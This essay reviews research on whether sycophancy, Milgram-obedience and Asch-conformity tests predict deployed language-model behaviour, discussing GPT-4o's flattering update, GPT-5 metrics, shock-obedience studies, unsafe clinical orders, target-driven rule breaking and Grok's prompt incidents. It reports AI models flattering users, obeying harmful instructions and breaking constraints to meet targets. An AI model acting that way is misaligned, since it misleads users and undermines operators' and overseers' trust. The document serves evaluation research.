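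### A new reward for pleasing users

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect qualities including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people can also favour replies that agree with them. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

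A simplified example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the score of a reply is:

score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user-approval reward

Suppose user approval has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*. A frank reply earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from user approval, while a flattering reply earns 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher when *w* is 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66), but the flattering reply scores higher when *w* is 0.4 (0.72 to 0.68). If *w* starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2, a developer who tests them separately will see no problem, but the model will learn to flatter when they are combined.

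OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH also blamed its flattery on too much weight given to exchanges that users had liked. Retraining the update without the thumbs data and comparing the two models would be a stronger test. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes.

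OpenAI's two public accounts also differ slightly on whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training was new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter, earlier post, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, but describes the ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models. The longer post describes them as an additional reward signal introduced with this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

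### What each check measured

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
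| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Favourable |

The safety result comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that OpenAI first narrowed many candidates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The other results come from OpenAI's longer post.

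None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Because the update had no sycophancy score, the episode is evidence of a gap in coverage, but it doesn't show that good scores on sycophancy tests fail to carry over to real use.

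The A/B test is the most surprising failure because it was the most realistic check. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of people using the old one. These are real users with their own reasons for talking to the model, so the usual worries about scripts and simulated users don't apply. The test failed because OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign of quality after rewarding the model for them in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test.

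Usage has a similar weakness, because a count of daily visits can't distinguish people who return for good advice from people who return for pleasant praise. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates this way implicitly selects for models that keep people coming back.

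The complaints after release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on how everyone else rated the update. The average user may have liked it as much as the A/B testers did. If so, the test correctly predicted what users would like, and the mistake was to treat liking a reply as proof that it served the user well.

Accounts differ on how clearly the expert checks warned of sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH, though this discussion may have taken place outside the formal review. Either way, OpenAI had some warning, but released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

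One correct warning from testers isn't enough to show that expert judgement predicts behaviour better than measurement does. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about versions that caused no trouble. If they had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one would have been little evidence of a problem.

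After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, objects that a new sycophancy test won't catch the next failure that nobody has thought to measure. It calls for testing everything in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly get wrong, and for giving expert testers something like a veto. Testing against the Model Spec would have covered this case, since the Spec already included sycophancy.

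### Would a published pressure test have caught it?

Steven Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked soon after the rollback what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them (sjadler, 2025, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*). At least one was available, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

A pushback test such as *SycEval* would not have been enough on its own, because much of the behavior people complained about in April occurred without the user objecting to anything. In one exchange that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A model could give this kind of encouragement and still stand by its correct answer to every algebra problem when a user disputes it.

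The update may also have made the model quicker to give up correct answers, in which case *SycEval* would have detected a change. But the weak correlations between the parts of *Syco-bench* suggest that a model can become more flattering without yielding more.

A first-reply test such as *ELEPHANT* would have been much closer to the situations in which users saw the problem. OpenAI could have given HH and GG the same weak business plans and one-sided accounts of arguments, then compared how often each model approved. Users noticed the change within a couple of days, so the difference was probably large enough that a fairly small test could have detected it.

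Ordinary users have invented rough versions of this test. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. One user proposed weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Others looked for superlatives at the start of replies, or gave the same prompt to a competitor's model. Some noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answers depending on how they asked, which is closer to what pushback tests measure.

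These posts date from July to December 2025, so they mostly concern later versions. Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't show how common the behaviour was. Users' memories of when the model changed may also be unreliable. One person recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and complained only about the versions after May.

There seems to be no published sycophancy test of the withdrawn version, so the question can't be answered directly. OpenAI doesn't give a score for it in either of its posts. Outside researchers had less than a week to test the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed the system prompt partway through, so tests run on Saturday and Monday would have measured different versions of the product.

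Even a suitable test needs a sensible pass mark. GG was already sycophantic, so requiring each update to be no worse than the last would have set a low standard for HH. Sycophancy can also build up slowly under such a rule. If the test can't reliably detect a rise of two percentage points, five updates in a row could each add two points, ten in total, without any of them failing. A fixed limit, or a comparison with a much older version, would avoid this.

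### GPT-5: an offline score and a change in live traffic

OpenAI did publish sycophancy measurements for its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released in August, reports results from a fixed set of messages and from real conversations. The fixed messages resemble real traffic, and OpenAI chose them because they could draw out a bad response. For the real conversations, it randomly sampled replies from early A/B tests. Both measurements compare gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, with the most recent GPT-4o.

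| Sycophancy measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score | 0.145 | 0.052 | −64% |
| Live traffic, free users | not published | not published | −69% |
| Live traffic, paid users | not published | not published | −75% |

The offline percentage is calculated from the two scores, while OpenAI published the live reductions directly. The offline test correctly predicted the direction of the change and came fairly close to its relative size. This is unusually direct evidence that laboratory results carry over to deployment, because few developers publish both kinds of measurement for the same pair of models. OpenAI also used this A/B test to measure sycophancy itself, which it had not done with the one in April.

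The result is much weaker evidence of how often GPT-5 is sycophantic. A 69% reduction would leave about 1.6% of replies to free users sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate was 5%, and about 6% if it was 20%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, and the offline score can't replace them because the test messages were selected to be difficult. That score may not be a percentage of replies either, as the system card describes it only as reflecting the level of sycophancy.

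One pair of models isn't enough to show that the offline test ranks models correctly, either. The slower gpt-5-thinking had the lowest offline score, 0.040, but the system card has no live figure for it. The baseline was a later GPT-4o than the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so we can't tell from these numbers how HH would have scored.

GPT-5's training also makes its offline and live-traffic results harder to compare. OpenAI trained the model on conversations resembling real traffic, scored its responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. If similar graders produced that reward and both later sets of results, they could all miss the same kinds of flattery. A model that learned to flatter in those ways would score better both offline and in live traffic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that training against obvious sycophancy may eventually produce a subtler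 kind that people don't notice.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside study, supports the direction of the change. When the researchers used the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit used conversations about delusions, which give a model far more opportunity to be sycophantic than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so this rate is consistent with a large fall in sycophancy in live traffic.

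The same audit also shows that a score can go out of date within two months. The researchers tested GPT-5 through the programming interface in October and compared their results with those the benchmark's developers got in August. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones. In October, positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, which makes a general change in the testing method a less likely explanation.

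In October 2025, OpenAI added evaluations for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania. It built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Where sycophancy arises in training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges the common view that models become sycophantic because developers train them on people's preferences. OpenAI's explanation of the April update fits that view. The researchers tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured changes from right to wrong answers with *SycEval*, social sycophancy with *ELEPHANT*, and agreement with opinions that the user had stated in a short autobiography.

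The training stages that matter most here are supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, which usually comes next. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the one that a judge preferred.

| Sycophancy score (%) | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SycEval*, SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
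| *SycEval*, OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| *SycEval*, Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| *ELEPHANT*, SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| *ELEPHANT*, OLMo 3 7B | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| *ELEPHANT*, Tülu 3 8B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score before preference training began. The largest single increase after fine-tuning was in OLMo's agreement with users' opinions, which rose by 11.7 points during a separate final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

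The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, and checked that strengthening or weakening it changed the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning and preference data activated this pattern to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. For all three models, the four datasets that activated the pattern most were fine-tuning datasets.

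This is compatible with OpenAI's account. Yang, Zehr and colleagues ask where a model's general level of sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI was explaining a sudden rise between two versions of a model that had already been through all these stages. A new reward could easily cause such a rise even if most of the sycophancy was there before. The preferred replies in the study's data also activated the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones did, so preference data can push a model toward sycophancy even when the overall scores barely change.

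The training methods also differed, because the three models learned from existing sets of ranked replies, whereas OpenAI added ratings from users of its product. Preference training may have indirectly influenced the earlier fine-tuning stage, since larger, preference-trained models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. All three models are much smaller than GPT-4o, so the same proportions may not hold for it.

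For a developer, the difference affects where to look for the problem. Removing the thumbs signal could undo a sudden jump like the one in April but leave most of a model's sycophancy in place, much as OpenAI's rollback left users with GG. Testing for sycophancy after each stage of training would show which kind of problem the developer has, when it is much easier to act on than after release.

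## Do obedience experiments predict how models treat operators' instructions?

OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o by editing its system prompt. This can work because developers train chat models to follow standing instructions from whoever deploys them. An operator can also use the system prompt to give an instruction that the model should refuse, and Milgram's experiment seems a natural template for testing whether the model would refuse it.

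### Two Milgram experiments with very different results

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) puts 11 open models in the role of the teacher. A program with fixed messages plays the experimenter and the learner. When the learner repeats a pair of words in the wrong order, the experimenter tells the model to press the next of 12 buttons. The model must begin its reply with PRESSED or REFUSE and can then add a comment. After each refusal, the experimenter gives a more insistent order, up to five in a run. The run ends if the model still refuses after the fifth.

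The researchers made three changes to this procedure, separately and in combination. One deleted the model's comments from the history, leaving only the words PRESSED and REFUSE. Another turned the last order into a threat to shut the model down. The third entered a press for every odd-numbered shock without consulting the model, as though the model had chosen it. Each model went through each of the eight resulting conditions 30 times, for 2,640 runs in all.

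Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that most models reached or approached the final shock in at least one run, but most runs ended sooner. Their counts add up to 800 runs with a final shock, or 30% of all runs. In the condition closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no inserted presses, 65 of 330 runs (20%) reached the final shock, compared with 65% of Milgram's men.

Three models account for 63 of those 65 runs. LFM2-24B gave the final shock in 28 of its 30 runs, gpt-oss-20B in 20 and Gemma 3n in 15. Six of the 11 models never gave it in this condition, and Kimi K2.5 never gave it in any condition. The average therefore depends mostly on which models the researchers included.

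In CTech's interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, describes an experiment with much higher obedience. He says his team tested models including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a Kimi model. In 79% of 80 runs, the model continued to 450 volts.

The two teams used different models and also handled refusals differently. When a model refused because it was an AI, Ben-Zion's team told it to imagine that it was human. This removes one reason for refusing and turns the rest of the run into role-play, so the 79% may partly measure how models portray a human participant. Operators rarely give models a similar instruction.

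Both teams stress that models continued despite signs of reluctance. Pihlakas and Dagohoy saw expressions of distress in their logs but did not count them, so their refusal figures are firmer evidence. In the condition closest to Milgram's, LFM2 first refused at around the ninth button on average, and it usually continued after a couple more orders. Ben-Zion's team later asked the models to judge their own actions, and the models rated a 450-volt shock as less moral than a 300-volt one. The models could therefore rank the shocks morally, but they need not have believed the victim was real, since readers can also rank the crimes in a novel.

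### Obedience, repetition or fiction?

A model that keeps pressing may be deferring to the experimenter. Such deference would be a risk wherever an operator gives a harmful instruction. The model may also be continuing a pattern, since a language model bases each reply on the text so far, and a long run of presses can make another more likely. That would matter mainly in long tasks with many similar steps. Or the model may be playing a part in a familiar story, in which case the result may have little bearing on ordinary work.

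Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that repetition contributes. Two of their changes are relevant to this. The following rates combine the runs with and without the shutdown threat.

| Runs that reached the final shock | Model chose every press | Program inserted every other press |
|---|---|---|
| Model's comments kept | 19% (126 of 660) | 31% (204 of 660) |
| Model's comments deleted | 33% (215 of 660) | 39% (255 of 660) |

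The rise from 19% to 31% seems to support the repetition hypothesis, but it could occur even if the model paid no attention to the earlier presses, because inserting presses halves the number of decisions the model makes. A model with a 15% chance of stopping for good at each decision, whatever came before, would reach the end in 14% of runs with 12 decisions and 38% of runs with six.

Deleting the comments is a cleaner comparison because it leaves the number of decisions unchanged. The effect was largest for DeepSeek-V3. When it chose every press, it gave the final shock in none of 60 runs with its comments kept and 34 of 60 with them deleted. The deletion leaves a bare list of presses, a pattern the model might continue. But it also removes the model's earlier objections, which might have helped it to stop. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose another condition in which the model can't see its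 past actions. If obedience fell sharply in that condition, repetition would be a more convincing explanation.

Whatever the cause, this result matters for agents because developers often shorten an agent's history to save money or make room for other information. They may keep its actions but drop its remarks, so a model that passes an obedience test with its full transcript could do worse once deployed.

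The shutdown threat made almost no difference overall. Models gave the final shock in 31% of runs with the threat and 30% without it. But the threat came only as the fifth and last insistent order, so a model that gave in earlier never received it.

Some of the compliance may come from the software around the model. When a reply didn't begin in the required format, the program discarded it and prompted the model again. Depending on the condition, 33% to 62% of gpt-oss-120b's replies and 32% to 48% of gpt-oss-20B's were invalid, while Gemma and Qwen produced almost no invalid replies. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of the invalid replies were refusals but have not confirmed this.

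A simple example shows how retries could turn refusals into compliance. Suppose a model gives a badly formatted refusal 60% of the time and a properly formatted press the other 40%. If the software allows five attempts, then:

P(press) = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

A model that tried to refuse more than half the time would still press nearly every time. This could easily happen in deployment too, because it depends on a retry rule that agent software also uses. Recognising refusals in any format would fix the problem, as would training models to refuse in the required format. Training models to be more defiant wouldn't help.

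The fiction explanation is harder to test, because descriptions of Milgram's experiment are so common in training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to measure how recognizing an experiment affects a model's behavior, using Asch's line-matching task. When the prompt described the task as routine, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group's wrong answer. When the prompt labeled the task a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. With an unfamiliar task of the same structure, the label raised conformity to 39.2%. The label had almost no effect on two Llama models.

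Bose acknowledges that the experiment's name may have served as a hint about what to do. Without a label, a model might not recognise Milgram's experiment or change its behaviour in the same way. But Pihlakas and Dagohoy also tested gpt-oss-120B, so recognition is a serious alternative explanation for at least that model. Running the obedience test with the same structure but an invented setting, as Bose did for conformity, would be a useful check.

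Treating a scene as unreal could push behaviour in either direction. Bose cites work in which reasoning models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal. The opposite happened in a robot experiment described in the news report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026). GPT-5.6 controlled an armed delivery robot and came across a man beating a warehouse worker. It shot the attacker in seven of ten runs when its only instruction was to deliver the parcel, but in one of ten when the researchers told it that it was in a simulation. Nobody had ordered it to shoot, so this wasn't a test of obedience, and there were only ten runs per condition. Still, researchers can't assume that models behave worse in fiction and correct the score downwards.

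### When following the operator is correct

Participants in Milgram's experiment should have refused every order to continue by the time they reached the last switches on the panel, but most of what operators tell a model to do is harmless. OpenAI's Model Spec places operators' instructions above users' and below OpenAI's own rules. Anthropic's guidance for Claude compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose unusual instructions the model should generally follow if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for them. For example, a bank can tell its assistant not to comment on share prices without explaining why, but it can't properly use the assistant to deceive customers in ways that harm them.

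A test that contains only harmful instructions gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Suppose model E follows 99% of legitimate instructions and 20% of harmful ones, while model F follows 80% and 10%. F would do better on such a test because it obeys half as many harmful instructions. But if 20 of every 10,000 instructions are harmful, F would obey two of them and refuse nearly 2,000 legitimate instructions, while E would obey four and refuse about 100. Which model is preferable depends on how bad the harmful instructions are, and the developer can make that judgment only if the test includes both kinds of instruction.

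The variants of Milgram's experiment suggest which features of an operator's position might matter. Haslam and colleagues found that people's obedience depended on, among other things, how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, and how close the participant was to the learner. A system prompt is usually directive and consistent, the operator is a legitimate authority, and the person who might be harmed may never appear in the conversation. If these factors affected models as they affect people, the operator's position would favour obedience. Other factors have no clear equivalent. For example, Milgram's participants obeyed less when the experimenter was out of the room, but it is hard to say what would count as distance between an operator and a model.

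What counts as a failure can also depend on whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to give it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to follow a rule backed by fines of various sizes. Compliance collapsed across models when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption, and also when the board had ordered cost reductions. If the manager can grant exemptions, an agent that accepts one is doing its job. Breaking the rule after the board's order is more worrying, because a general order to cut costs doesn't include permission to break rules.

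GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 nearly always complied, whether the rule was a command or a recommendation, but Grok and DeepSeek largely stopped complying when the wording was weaker than a command. A ranking of models by how often they obey commands could therefore be wrong for an operator who writes rules as recommendations, as many people do out of politeness.

Status alone can also affect compliance. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent asked another for something unsafe, and the researchers varied which of them had the higher status. Agents complied more often when the requester had the higher status. This is the same direction of effect as in the human experiments, but some requests were as mild as telling a dirty joke, and a judge counted any partial answer as compliance. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether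 an assistant would help an operator defraud customers.

### Unsafe medical orders, given to models and to nurses

Medical experiments are closer to real work, because a harmful order can look much like an ordinary one. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* tested 20 models on about 10.1 million prompts. The prompts used either invented cases with a safe and an unsafe option, or real discharge recommendations to which the researchers had added an unsafe, contradictory request. Each prompt was either neutral or contained one of six kinds of pressure, such as a claim of authority, a threat, or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. The researchers ran the prompts with and without a short reminder to verify the order, or to escalate it if it seemed unsafe.

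| Harmful responses | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Real discharge recommendations | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All prompts | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Harmful responses were most common under authority and transferred responsibility, and least common with the neutral prompts. The reminder lowered the rates but did not change this pattern. This is fairly good evidence for the direction of the effect, because the same cases appeared with and without pressure.

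The rates are much less certain. The published average of 11.7% harmful responses depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers ran. The averages imply that about 84% of the responses came from invented cases and about three quarters followed a reminder. Giving the invented and real cases equal weight and leaving out the reminder would raise the average to about 29%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a hospital's assistant would do harm, because most real orders are safe and the rates include mistakes that models make without any pressure.

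Without the reminder, models gave harmful responses more than four times as often on the real recommendations as on the invented cases. The real cases also had a different format, in which the unsafe request contradicted the original advice, so the difference can't be attributed to realism alone. Still, a hospital that tested a model only on invented cases could badly underestimate how often the model would fail on the hospital's own documents.

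Two studies of nurses at work also produced very different results. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, published by Charles Hofling and colleagues in 1966, an unknown caller posing as a doctor phoned nurses on duty and told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were ready to give the drug, which was harmless, when an observer stopped them. When the researchers only described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would not have given it.

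Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), but they used Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues before acting. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. The caller used the name of a doctor known at the hospital, which should have made obedience more likely, if anything.

A forecast based on Hofling's study would have been wrong by more than 80 percentage points, even though the profession was the same and the order was very similar. Several things changed between the two studies, so they can't show whether familiarity or consultation mattered more. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies.

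Both changes have rough equivalents for language models. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about the correct dose of a common drug and much less about a company's internal procedures. The model may therefore detect a dangerous medical order but miss an equally dangerous instruction about unfamiliar equipment. An obedience test that uses only well-known hazards could make the model look safer than it would be in a specialised product.

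Developers can more easily control whether a model can consult someone. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's models could only press or refuse, whereas a deployed agent might be able to ask a supervisor or leave a task unfinished. The clinical reminder to verify or escalate cut harmful responses to the real recommendations by nearly half. But it also raised doubts about the order's safety, and that warning may have helped as much as the suggestion to ask someone. A realistic test should give the agent the options it will have in use and record whether it takes them.

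### Cheating on request and cheating to meet a target

Comparing models with people on the same instructions gives a more useful reference point than Milgram's 65%. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. In its main task, a person reports the result of a die roll and earns more for a higher number. Some participants, the principals, wrote instructions for an agent to report for them. The researchers gave these instructions to human agents and to GPT-4, which also received a description of the task and the payments.

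When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 usually complied and most human agents did not. The comparison is informative because people and the model received the same requests. However, the human agents had to tell a lie themselves, and a model may not treat a made-up die roll as important. The size of the gap may also have changed a lot because the models are old. Companies have since replaced even those added in later tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

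The choice of models may also have raised the measured compliance. Köbis and colleagues planned to include Llama 2 but dropped it because its answers were poor. The problems they list include unrelated text and failure to comply with the instruction. They were probably describing incompetence, but excluding a model partly for not complying can remove refusals from the results of a compliance study, unless the researchers separate refusals from failures to understand.

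The other half of the research concerns the people who give instructions. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, the more than 8,000 participants in the 13 studies were significantly more likely to cheat when they could delegate the task to an AI. The increase was especially large when they could set a broad goal without spelling out the cheating. Operators may behave similarly. Someone who would never write "falsify the safety records" might tell an agent to reach a 98% pass rate and not look closely at how it gets there.

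ODCV-Bench (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of instruction. In its 40 work scenarios, an agent's performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In the "mandated" version, the operator explicitly demands the result that requires a violation. In the "incentivized" version, the operator makes no such demand, but the agent can meet its target by breaking the constraint. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%.

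Comparing the two versions helps identify why a model breaks the constraint. A model that breaks it only when ordered to is probably deferring to the operator, while one that also breaks it to meet a target has a problem that no Milgram-style test would detect. A model may also break the constraint to meet a target but refuse an explicit order to do so, because the order can make the wrongdoing obvious. Li and colleagues also found that models often recognised their own actions as unethical when they judged them separately afterwards, much like the models in Ben-Zion's experiment.

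*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measured this gap between judgement and action by asking OLMo-3, an open model, which action would be wrong in a scenario and comparing its answer with what it did. The model took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of scenarios that gave it an incentive to do so, and in 58% of those where the operator explicitly ordered it to. The researchers selected the scenarios partly by how the model had acted, so these percentages don't describe its behaviour in general.

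They also removed the incentive and left the rest of each scenario unchanged. The model still gave the wrong action a probability of 28% when choosing immediately and 16% when judging after deliberation, a gap of 12 percentage points. Adding the incentive widened the gap by only about five points. Most of the difference between the model's judgement and its action seems to come from how it reaches each answer. Without this control, a researcher could easily attribute the whole gap to pressure.

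These tests resemble an operator's instructions much more closely than electric-shock experiments do, and an operator could adapt them to its own rules and targets. However, outsiders cannot easily check whether the scores predict how models behave in deployment, because operators usually keep their system prompts and conversation records private.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Two public incidents offer limited evidence of what happens when a deployed model's instructions change. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and runs a Grok account on the social network X that answers users' posts, so it is both the developer and the operator for that account.

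In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated company policies. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised stricter reviews of changes and round-the-clock monitoring.

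The July incident was more serious. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and xAI apologised a few days later. xAI said that an update to code outside the language model had, for 16 hours, made the bot susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. The update brought back old instructions, including not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging.

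If xAI's account is right, both cases are strong evidence that changed instructions can quickly alter a deployed model's behaviour, since the model stayed the same. In May, Grok seems to have followed a fairly direct order, as in an obedience experiment. In July, it praised Hitler without being told to. An instruction to match the tone of a post exposed it to pressure from users, which a test with only explicit harmful orders would probably have missed.

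The incidents can't show that any obedience test predicts behavior in deployment, because nobody had published an estimate of how Grok would respond to these instructions before the instructions went live. xAI also didn't say what share of replies were affected, so there is no rate from deployment to compare with a test score. No other company's model received the same instructions on the same posts, so the incidents can't show whether Grok is more obedient than its competitors. The incidents became known because they went badly, while any improper instructions that Grok or another model ignored would have attracted little attention.

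The evidence also comes from a company that would find it less damaging to blame the prompt than the model, and outsiders could not rerun the July bot with its original code. It would be useful to test other models with those lines in their system prompts. If they mostly don't behave the same way, then Grok's training was also part of the cause.

xAI did come close to running the right test, but only afterwards. It says that it found the responsible lines in July through a series of experiments, including removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. The company could have run much the same comparison before the update, by giving Grok the old and new instructions with a sample of recent posts and estimating how many replies would be unacceptable. Checking that estimate against the first hours of real replies would have supplied the forecast that both incidents lack.

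## Do conformity experiments predict how AI agents influence one another at work?

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Agents that share a task also respond to one another's messages, usually without a person reading them. This is often useful, because one agent can catch another's mistakes. But if agents give up correct answers whenever the others disagree, one mistake can spread through the whole group.

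Most of the evidence comes from versions of Asch's experiment with invented participants. A few studies let real agents interact, and a little evidence comes from outside the laboratory.

### How an Asch-style test of a model works

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark for conformity in language models, in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. The models they tested are now old, but later tests follow much the same steps.

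The model first answers 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions alone. It then sees each question again, this time below the invented answers of six other agents, and answers last. In the simplest version, all six give the same wrong answer. The score uses only the questions that the model got right alone:

conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong with the group ÷ questions right alone

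Two other versions add earlier rounds of discussion. In "Trust", the six agents were right in the earlier rounds and are wrong now, while "Doubt" reverses this. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

| Right answers that became wrong | Group wrong, no history | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
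| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the version of the test. Qwen2-7B looks far more easily led than Llama 3.1 8B when the group is simply wrong, but Llama does much worse in the Doubt version. Someone choosing between them would need to know whether the other agents in the product had a good or bad record.

Weng and colleagues treat all three columns as conformity, but a model that fails in Doubt has rejected the group's answer. It may have learned to distrust the group. In the published example, its own earlier answers also differ from the group's, so it may just be continuing a pattern of disagreement. Either way, this is a different fault from giving in, and making the model more independent could make it worse.

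The formula also counts any change to a wrong answer, even one that nobody in the group gave, so an unstable model would score badly without any influence from the group. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that when models abandoned a correct answer, their new answers clustered on the option the group had named instead of scattering over the others, a pattern that instability alone wouldn't produce.

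As in *SycoBench-600*, the researchers scored models on both resisting wrong answers and accepting correct ones. Their main conclusion is that remedies for conformity improve one of these abilities but worsen the other.

### Group size, dissent and plausible answers

Asch's subjects yielded more as the group grew to three, but not much more after that. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) tested whether 12 open models that can read images show the same pattern. In one task, the model sees three coloured squares, one of which is the reference, and chooses which of the other two matches it. The researchers kept only images that the model always got right alone. They then inserted up to ten wrong answers from other participants into the prompt and measured the probability that the model would choose the wrong square.

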